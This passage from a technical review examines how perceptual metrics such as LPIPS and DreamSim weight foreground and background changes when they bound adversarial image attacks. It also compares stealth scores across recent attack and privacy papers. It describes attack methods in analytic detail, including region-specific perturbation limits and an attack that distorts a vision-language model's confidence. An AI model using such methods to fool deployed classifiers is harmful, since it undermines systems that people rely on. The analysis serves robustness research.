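| Foreground colour, COCO | 58.3% | 60.5% |
| Background colour, COCO | 58.7% | 64.7% |
| Areas of "things", COCO | 58.7% | 53.8% |
| Areas of "stuff", COCO | 59.5% | 61.3% |

LPIPS scores tracked the background slightly more closely than the foreground on NIGHTS, and clearly more closely on COCO. DreamSim scores tracked the foreground more closely on NIGHTS, but tracked both about equally on COCO. DreamSim therefore clearly gives the foreground more weight than LPIPS does, but it may not weight the foreground above the background for every kind of picture. Fu and colleagues generated the NIGHTS images from prompts that each name a single category, so most show one prominent subject. The COCO triplets were random combinations of ordinary photographs.

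Similarly, in searches of photo collections, the nearest matches by LPIPS often shared the query picture's background colour but not its subject. When the query was a sketch, LPIPS tended to return photographs with white or grey backgrounds.

Some of DreamSim's preference comes from its training on human choices. Fu and colleagues compared attention maps from DINO, one of DreamSim's three networks, before and after that training. Afterwards, the maps covered more of the whole object, such as the full body of a fish, and less of the background. This suggests that people relied heavily on the object when they judged the NIGHTS images, though it is little evidence about pictures without a prominent subject.

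### Does LPIPS neglect the background?

LPIPS does not generally neglect the background, at least when changes are large, contrary to what Azizmalayeri and Rohban argue. Wickrema and colleagues did not find that it penalised background damage much less than foreground damage, and it matched photographs by the colour of their backgrounds. But the F2B ratios point to a weaker preference for the foreground, and several differences between the experiments could explain why it did not show up elsewhere.

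F2B measures change per pixel, while the matching tests reflect each region's total contribution. A large background contributes a large share of the LPIPS average. For example, if the object fills 30% of the picture and each foreground position reacts 19% more strongly to the same change, the background still supplies about 66% of the total distance when the whole picture changes equally. LPIPS can therefore match pictures by their backgrounds and still be slightly more sensitive to each pixel of the object.

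This does not explain the MITRE result, which compared damaged areas of similar size, but the strength of the damage might. The LPIPS distance at each position has an upper limit, so heavy damage may push most positions towards similarly high values, wherever they are in the image. The average would then depend mostly on how many positions the damage reached.

For example, suppose that a change of size t contributes

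$$\frac{w\,t^2}{1+w\,t^2}$$

at each position, where the sensitivity w is 1.19 in the foreground and 1 in the background. These numbers are invented, but they show the effect. With t = 0.1, the foreground contributes 19% more than the background. With t = 5, it contributes only 0.6% more. Wickrema and colleagues' tests on pictures of buildings show a similar levelling off. The LPIPS score dropped steeply after slight blurring, then changed little as the blur increased. Adversarial changes are usually much smaller, so differences in sensitivity can still affect them.

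An attack also searches for changes that fool the classifier at a small LPIPS distance, while blur and shadows are applied without such a search. LPIPS could be equally sensitive to typical damage in the foreground and background and still have more blind spots in the background. The MITRE test would miss those blind spots even though an attack would find them.

The backbones and image sizes may also matter. Fu and colleagues used AlexNet with learned weights, while the LPIPS attacks of Laidlaw and colleagues omit learned weights. The larger F2B gap came from CIFAR-10, where a single position in a deep layer can depend on much of the tiny image, which mixes foreground and background. The MITRE test used much larger photographs.

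The levelling off at high distances seems the most likely main reason, because it follows from how LPIPS works and appears in MITRE's own results. Researchers could test this explanation by repeating the experiment with faint noise of the same L2 size in each region. If LPIPS then gave a larger distance for the foreground, the two sets of results would no longer conflict.

### Allowing larger changes in the background

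Some attacks favour the background on purpose. Tong, Guo and colleagues, in *Towards Robustness against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples*, argue that an attacker often needs to avoid suspicion, not to stay invisible, and that people look mainly at the most eye-catching part of a picture. Their dual-perturbation attack gives each region its own limit:

$$\max_{\delta}\;\mathcal{L}(h(x+\delta),y)+\lambda\,S(x+\delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\circ F(x)\|_p\le\epsilon_F,\;\;\|\delta\circ B(x)\|_p\le\epsilon_B$$

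F(x) and B(x) are the foreground and background masks, and ∘ multiplies the change by a mask pixel by pixel. The background limit ε_B is several times the foreground limit ε_F.

Strong noise in the background could attract attention, so the term S rewards images in which the object stands out. The attack calculates S with DeepGaze II, a network that predicts where people will look. DeepGaze II gives each pixel a share of the viewer's attention, and S is the sum of the shares in the foreground. The weight λ sets how much S matters compared with fooling the classifier.

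The attack starts from random noise that stays within both the foreground and background limits. At each step it splits the change into foreground and background parts, moves each part in the direction that increases the objective, and brings each back within its limit. It then merges the two parts and computes the next gradient on the whole image.

In the main experiment on ten ImageNet classes, the L2 limits were 2 for the foreground and 20 for the background. If the foreground fills 55% of the picture, these limits allow a typical change per colour value of slightly under 2/255 in the foreground and about 20/255 in the background. A classifier trained on ordinary L2 attacks of size 2 correctly classified fewer than 10% of the attacked images. Training on the dual-perturbation attack raised accuracy by up to 40 percentage points. It also raised accuracy against ordinary L2 attacks larger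 than 3 by about 20 points, with little loss on unaltered images.

These gains may come from the size of the training changes rather than their location in the background. The new classifier trained on changes about ten times as large as those used for the ordinary one, and Tong and colleagues did not train a classifier on L2 attacks of size 20 spread over the whole image for comparison. The test set had only 100 images, enough to detect a gain of 40 points but not to measure small differences.

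The results are evidence against the concern that training on background changes leaves a classifier weak elsewhere. The new classifier's loss gradients had sharper object edges and less background noise, which Tong and colleagues interpret as a sign that it relied less on the background.

It is less certain whether the attacked images look unsuspicious. DeepGaze II usually assigned over 90% of the predicted attention to the foreground, even after the attack, but Tong and colleagues had also used DeepGaze II to define the foreground. They did not ask people whether the images looked suspicious.

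*Attack Anything* (2024) leaves the objects untouched and replaces the area around them with a pattern optimised to stop object detectors from finding them.

### Marks on smooth backgrounds

People may notice noise on a plain wall or a clear sky even if they look mostly at the object. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2022) show in *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity* that a well-known attack leaves easily visible marks on smooth backgrounds, even though it keeps the L2 change small. They argue that people are more sensitive to changes in smooth regions than to changes along edges or in complex textures.

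Their own attack splits the image into coarse structure and fine detail with a wavelet transform, and penalises only changes to the coarse part:

$$D(x,x')=\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_1$$

Here φ rebuilds the image without its fine detail, so the attack can alter fine detail without penalty. Most of its changes fall along the edges of objects. On CIFAR-10, adding the penalty reduced the average coarse change from 0.07 to 0.03, while the L2 size of the whole change fell only from 0.29 to 0.26. The penalty therefore mainly altered the kind of change rather than the amount. Luo and colleagues judged visibility from example images and automatic scores, and did not test it with people.

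Quan's master's thesis, *Exploiting Human Perception for Adversarial Attacks* (2020), asked people for their judgments. Its method classifies each pixel as part of a smooth area, an edge or a texture, and multiplies the change there by 1, 0.3 or 0.5 respectively before computing the L2 distance. Because the L2 distance squares the weighted changes, a change on an edge counts 9% as much as the same change in a smooth area.

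Quan showed 21 volunteers 20 photographs, each with one version attacked under this distance and one attacked under plain L2. The volunteers found the first version closer to the original in 52.1% of their answers and the L2 version closer in 16.9%, and they could not decide in the other 31.0%. In one example, the L2 attack left what Quan calls a "strong watermark in the background".

The search method probably contributes to that watermark, as does the L2 distance. The attack starts from a photograph of another class and gradually moves it towards the original, so traces of that photograph can remain if the search stops early. Attacks that follow the classifier's gradient start from the original, so they should not leave such traces.

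Neither experiment used LPIPS, but it might also discourage marks on smooth areas, because its rescaling of the activations can magnify changes there. If so, whether LPIPS discourages changes to a background would depend on the background's texture, and averaging results over skies, lawns and hedges could hide this dependence.

Zhao, Liang and colleagues, in *ObjectAdv*, reach the opposite conclusion from Tong and colleagues about which part of an image to attack. They use an image generator to alter only the object and preserve the background, because objects tend to contain more edges and texture and to influence the classifier more. Against a ResNet-50, their images had an average LPIPS distance of 0.053 from the originals, compared with 0.137 for DiffAttack, which alters the whole image. But confining DiffAttack to the object reduced its distance only to 0.127, so most of the difference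 must come from other parts of the new method.

### Is uneven treatment a fault?

Azizmalayeri and Rohban argue that the distance should have no built-in bias, because a classifier will adapt to the changes that the training attack favours and resist other changes less well.

The L2 norm, which some researchers prefer, weights all pixels equally but still penalizes some kinds of change more than others. An L2 limit can rule out a slight shift of the whole picture and still allow visible marks on a clear sky. Any distance has to make some changes count for more than others, so the choice of distance should depend on the purpose of the limit.

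Wickrema and colleagues, by contrast, say DreamSim has an algorithmic bias toward the foreground but regard it as an advantage because human vision has a similar bias. Their evidence for the human bias is a study of how people search scenes, which is different from noticing damage, and they did not ask people to rate the damaged photographs.

*Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (2026) offers some support for DreamSim as a model of what people notice. In its experiment, people judged whether generated pictures were the same as the originals. A low DreamSim distance predicted the answer "same", but a high PSNR did not. People therefore seem to overlook many changes that preserve the meaning of a scene. The result does not separate changes to the object from changes to the background, so it cannot show that people overlook background changes in particular.

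If the perturbation set should contain only invisible changes, the limit at each spot should match how easily people see a change there. It should be strict over a clear sky and looser over gravel or thick fur, whether in the foreground or the background. Some parts of an object, such as a cat's eyes, also need a stricter limit. But a metric that discounted all background changes would make the set too wide, because it would allow visible marks on plain walls.

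If the set should instead contain every change that keeps the correct label, the background needs much less protection. A photo of a dog keeps its label if the lawn behind the dog turns into sand. The limit only has to exclude background changes that hide the dog or add something that would alter the label. Changes to the dog itself need a tighter limit, because enough of them would turn it into another animal. For this purpose, a metric is right to penalize background changes much less than foreground changes, and penalizing them equally is too strict. The exception is a label such as "beach", which describes the whole scene.

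Researchers do not always keep these two aims apart. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) calls an attack "oracle-invariant" if people would still give the image its original label. To produce such attacks, it subtracts a multiple of the LPIPS distance from the classification loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{CE}-\lambda_{\text{LPIPS}}\cdot\text{LPIPS}(x,\hat{x})$$

With the multiple set to 1, it treats the attack as oracle-invariant because the altered images look similar to the originals. Looking similar is a stricter condition than keeping the label. The dog on sand would keep its label but would not look similar to the original, and an LPIPS penalty would discourage it.

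*The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) collects human comparisons of named aspects of images, such as lighting, object pose or background, and trains a metric to follow a text prompt. A researcher could in principle prompt the metric to ignore the background when the limit is meant to preserve labels, and to include the background when the limit is meant to restrict visible changes. The metric would still need testing against attacks on the metric itself.

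DreamSim has a fixed bias, so limiting attacks by DreamSim distance would probably push them towards the background. This is an inference from how DreamSim scores visible damage, as no published experiment seems to have measured F2B for such attacks. It may not hold for very small changes, because Ghazanfari and colleagues found that these can produce large DreamSim distances, and nobody has shown whether that weakness is greater in the foreground or the background.

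The effect would also depend on how much the classifier uses the background. *Top-GAP* (2024) trains classifiers to rely on a smaller part of the image, then attacks either the object's pixels or the background's. Attacks on the object fooled these classifiers more easily than attacks on the background. Against such a classifier, an attacker would gain less from changing the background, even if the limit allowed large changes there.

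## LPIPS as a limit or a stealth score in tools and recent attack papers

An LPIPS limit applies to every image that an attack produces. Several papers from 2026 instead limit the attack with a pixel norm and afterwards report the average LPIPS distance as a measure of stealth. Because the attack doesn't use LPIPS, it isn't searching for changes that LPIPS misses. But an average score doesn't limit the distance for any single image, and it is hard to know whether a score such as 0.07 is small.

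### What a score of 0.067 means

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, attacked models that answer questions about pictures. Some systems accept an answer only if the model's confidence in it is high. The attack changes each colour value by at most 8/255. It leaves the answer unchanged but lowers the model's confidence in correct answers and raises it in wrong ones.

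To show how large the changes were, the researchers scored two harmless operations in the same way.

| Change to the image | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Near-lossless JPEG compression | 0.006 | 0.967 |
| The attack (mean) | 0.067 | 0.892 |
| Two-pixel crop, then resizing | 0.074 | 0.696 |

The attack's LPIPS score is slightly lower than the crop's but about 11 times the compression's. If the score follows the standard formula, which squares the differences in activations, the attack changes the activations only about 3.3 times as much as compression does.

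The crop is a lenient standard for comparison because noise with the same LPIPS distance could be easier to see. The crop moves parts of the picture slightly and adds no noise, and LPIPS is somewhat sensitive to such shifts even when people overlook them. SSIM does not avoid this problem because it is even more sensitive to misaligned pixels, which probably explains the crop's poor SSIM score.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues call the changes small but do not claim they are invisible, and report that a minority are visible on close inspection. In Laidlaw and colleagues' study, people often noticed L-infinity changes of this size, although those attacks targeted a classifier trained to resist them.

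The mean of 0.067 also doesn't show how much the LPIPS distance varied between images. The highest distance for any attacked image was 0.385, nearly six times the mean. An LPIPS limit of 0.1 on each image would have ruled that image out, even though the mean is below 0.1.

The JPEG and crop scores come from the same version of LPIPS as the attack's score of 0.067, so they are more useful for comparison than the radius of 0.5 that Laidlaw and colleagues use for their LPIPS ball. Their paper probably uses a different version, so a score of 0.067 does not show that the attack is well inside that ball.

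### The same pixel limit with very different scores

*VeilLens* (Jin, Li and Sun, 2026) describes a tool for people who want to share a photograph without revealing details such as where they took it. A vision-language model looks for revealing details such as street signs and licence plates. The user chooses which ones to remove, and an image generator repaints them. The tool then checks whether the new picture still reveals too much.

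The table compares VeilLens with other ways of hiding a photograph's location, using 100 street photographs. Two of the other methods, MM-PGD and GeoShield, add adversarial changes. A higher PSNR means a smaller average squared change to the pixels.

| Method | Pixels changed | LPIPS | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurring any text | 0.5% | 0.006 | 47.7 |
| MM-PGD | 61.3% | 0.035 | 45.5 |
| VeilLens | 19.7% | 0.109 | 28.7 |
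| GPT-Image-2 (regenerates the picture) | 99.8% | 0.140 | 27.4 |
| Replacing random pixels | 9.8% | 0.143 | 36.3 |
| GeoShield | 99.3% | 0.273 | 34.2 |

MM-PGD and GeoShield had the same L-infinity limit of 8/255, but GeoShield's LPIPS distance was 7.7 times as large. (One of the paper's tables gives MM-PGD's limit as 0.5, but the largest measured change was about 0.035, close to 8/255.) Jin and colleagues conclude that an L-infinity limit is a poor guide to how different an image looks. They attribute the gap in LPIPS to MM-PGD changing a smaller share of pixels, since it alters only regions that matter to a scene classifier.

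The number of changed pixels explains only part of the difference. GeoShield changed about 1.6 times as many pixels as MM-PGD, far short of 7.7, but the PSNR figures imply that its average squared change was roughly 14 times as large. Among the pixels each method altered, the typical change was about 5/255 for GeoShield and 1.7/255 for MM-PGD, so GeoShield used much more of its allowance at each pixel.

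The other rows confirm that the number of changed pixels is not enough to predict LPIPS distance. Replacing about a tenth of the pixels at random gave four times MM-PGD's LPIPS distance. The size of the changes is not enough either. GPT-Image-2's average squared change was almost five times GeoShield's, but its LPIPS distance was only half as large. A regenerated street scene can differ from the original in many pixel values and still keep similar edges and textures, whereas GeoShield adds a fine pattern across the scene.

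An image can lose important details and still have a low LPIPS score. Blurring meant to make the signs in a photograph unreadable gave an LPIPS distance of 0.006, the same distance that Khanmohammadi and colleagues report for near-lossless JPEG compression. The two figures come from different photographs and perhaps different backbones, so the exact match is a coincidence. But a low score for blurred text is expected, because LPIPS averages over positions and a distant sign covers few of them.

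This matters less for VeilLens than for an attack, because its users want certain details to disappear. In a study with 25 participants, they preferred the protected photograph to the original in 106 of 150 choices about sharing. They had seen overlays marking the edited regions, so the study shows that they found the edits acceptable, not that they failed to notice them.

The methods also differed in how well they protected the photographs. The strongest model tested placed 40.2% of the unprotected photographs within half a kilometre of their true location. MM-PGD reduced this to 30.4%, GeoShield to 25.2% and VeilLens to 14.6%. Some of MM-PGD's advantage in LPIPS may therefore come from its weaker attack. A fairer comparison would adjust GeoShield's limit until it gave the same protection as MM-PGD and then compare their LPIPS scores.

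### Why spreading a change can raise or lower the score

Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) found in *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* that attackers can lower their LPIPS distance by changing more pixels. The VeilLens comparison might suggest that changing fewer pixels can also lower it.

They studied attacks with an L1 limit, which restricts the sum of the absolute changes to all colour values. Such attacks often concentrate much of the allowed change in a few values. To force the attacks to spread their changes over more values, the researchers also capped the change to any one value. They chose the tightest cap that kept at least 95% of each attack's original success rate. The table shows results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

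| Attack | Cap | Success without and with cap | Median LPIPS without and with cap | Reduction in LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-L1 | 4/255 | 89.4%, 85.5% | 0.0155, 0.0049 | 68.2% |
| SLIDE | 8/255 | 86.6%, 83.7% | 0.0098, 0.0073 | 25.7% |
| FMN-L1 | 8/255 | 90.1%, 88.6% | 0.0041, 0.0025 | 38.1% |

LPIPS still fell for all three attacks when the researchers compared only images on which an attack succeeded both with and without the cap. The reduction was therefore not just the result of the capped attacks failing on harder images.

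A simple approximation reconciles this result with the one from VeilLens. For small changes, the standard LPIPS distance grows roughly with the square of their size. Suppose that an attack changes n colour values by the same amount t, and that LPIPS is about equally sensitive to all of them. Then, for some constant k,

$$d\approx k\,n\,t^2$$

An L-infinity limit of c lets the attack change every value by c, however many it changes. The distance is then about kc²n, which doubles when the attack changes twice as many values. An L1 limit of B forces the attack to divide a fixed total among the values, so t is B/n and the distance becomes

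$$d\approx \frac{k\,B^2}{n}$$

Under an L1 limit, the distance halves when the attack changes twice as many values, because the same total change is spread more thinly. Changing more values under an L-infinity limit instead increases the total change.

The measured distances moved in the predicted direction, but by less than the formula suggests. GeoShield's squared change was 14 times MM-PGD's, but its LPIPS distance was only 7.7 times as large. Shirian and colleagues compared capped and uncapped APGD-L1 attacks with the same total L1 change. Their figures imply that the cap reduced the sum of squared changes about eightfold, while LPIPS in the table fell only about threefold. One likely reason is that the uncapped attack's largest change was typically almost half the full colour range. LPIPS levels off for large changes, so it probably gave these peaks less weight than squaring would.

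The threefold and eightfold figures are not strictly comparable, because the researchers did not measure LPIPS in the test with matched totals. In the main comparison, the capped and uncapped attacks had the same L1 limit but may not have used the same amount of it, so part of the fall in LPIPS could come from a smaller total change rather than a more even one.

Shirian and colleagues say that their results support lower measured distortion but not human imperceptibility. The small starting values are another reason for caution. FMN-L1's median was 0.0041 without the cap, below the 0.006 that near-lossless JPEG compression scored in the study of vision-language models. If the two sets of scores are comparable, the 38% reduction may have made a mostly invisible change slightly smaller.

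### Reporting several metrics at once

Some researchers report several scores because no single one can be trusted. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* tests transfer attacks, which use one model to create images meant to fool other models. It adds a penalty on the largest change to any colour value and evaluates the results with nine measures of three kinds.

Six of the measures, including LPIPS, DISTS and PSNR, compare each altered image with its original. Two, NIQE and CLIP-IQA, rate the altered image by itself, which is closer to how someone who has never seen the original would judge it. The last, FID, compares the whole set of altered images with the whole set of originals.

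Different measures can rank the same attacks differently, which LPIPS alone would not show. With an L-infinity limit of 16/255, the OPS attack did worse than plain PGD on eight of the nine measures, and its LPIPS distance was almost twice as large (0.293 compared with 0.155). But the OPS images had a better NIQE score, which indicates that they look more natural. In another test, penalizing the sum of all changes gave a better NIQE score but a worse LPIPS score than penalizing the largest change.

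The paper also compares weak and strong attacks at equal success rates. At that limit, PGD fooled the models only 32% of the time, while OPS fooled them 96% of the time. PGD had looked stealthier mainly because it fooled the models less often. When the researchers varied the limits to equalize success rates, the stronger attacks generally had better scores than PGD because they needed much smaller changes to reach 32%. The same adjustment would help in comparing MM-PGD with GeoShield.

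The six measures that use the original will usually all improve when an attack makes smaller changes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than six independent confirmations would be. Adding the penalty to MI-FGSM, a common attack, improved all six and lowered LPIPS by 31%, but the PSNR scores imply that the average squared change also fell, by about 45%. The paper suggests that the penalty leaves fewer colour values at the limit, which would make the overall change smaller even though the largest change stays the same.

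The researchers also chose the penalty strength separately for each attack, using the same measures and the same 1,000 images on which they reported the results. This probably exaggerated the gains only slightly, because they had only one setting to choose. But since the scores were partly a target, they are not a fully independent check on stealth.

Average scores also cannot show which measure to trust when they disagree, or at what score people start to notice a change. The paper includes no human study. A test of the OPS and PGD images could ask some people to compare each altered image with its original and others to judge the altered image alone. NIQE might match people's judgments in the second task even if LPIPS matches them in the first.
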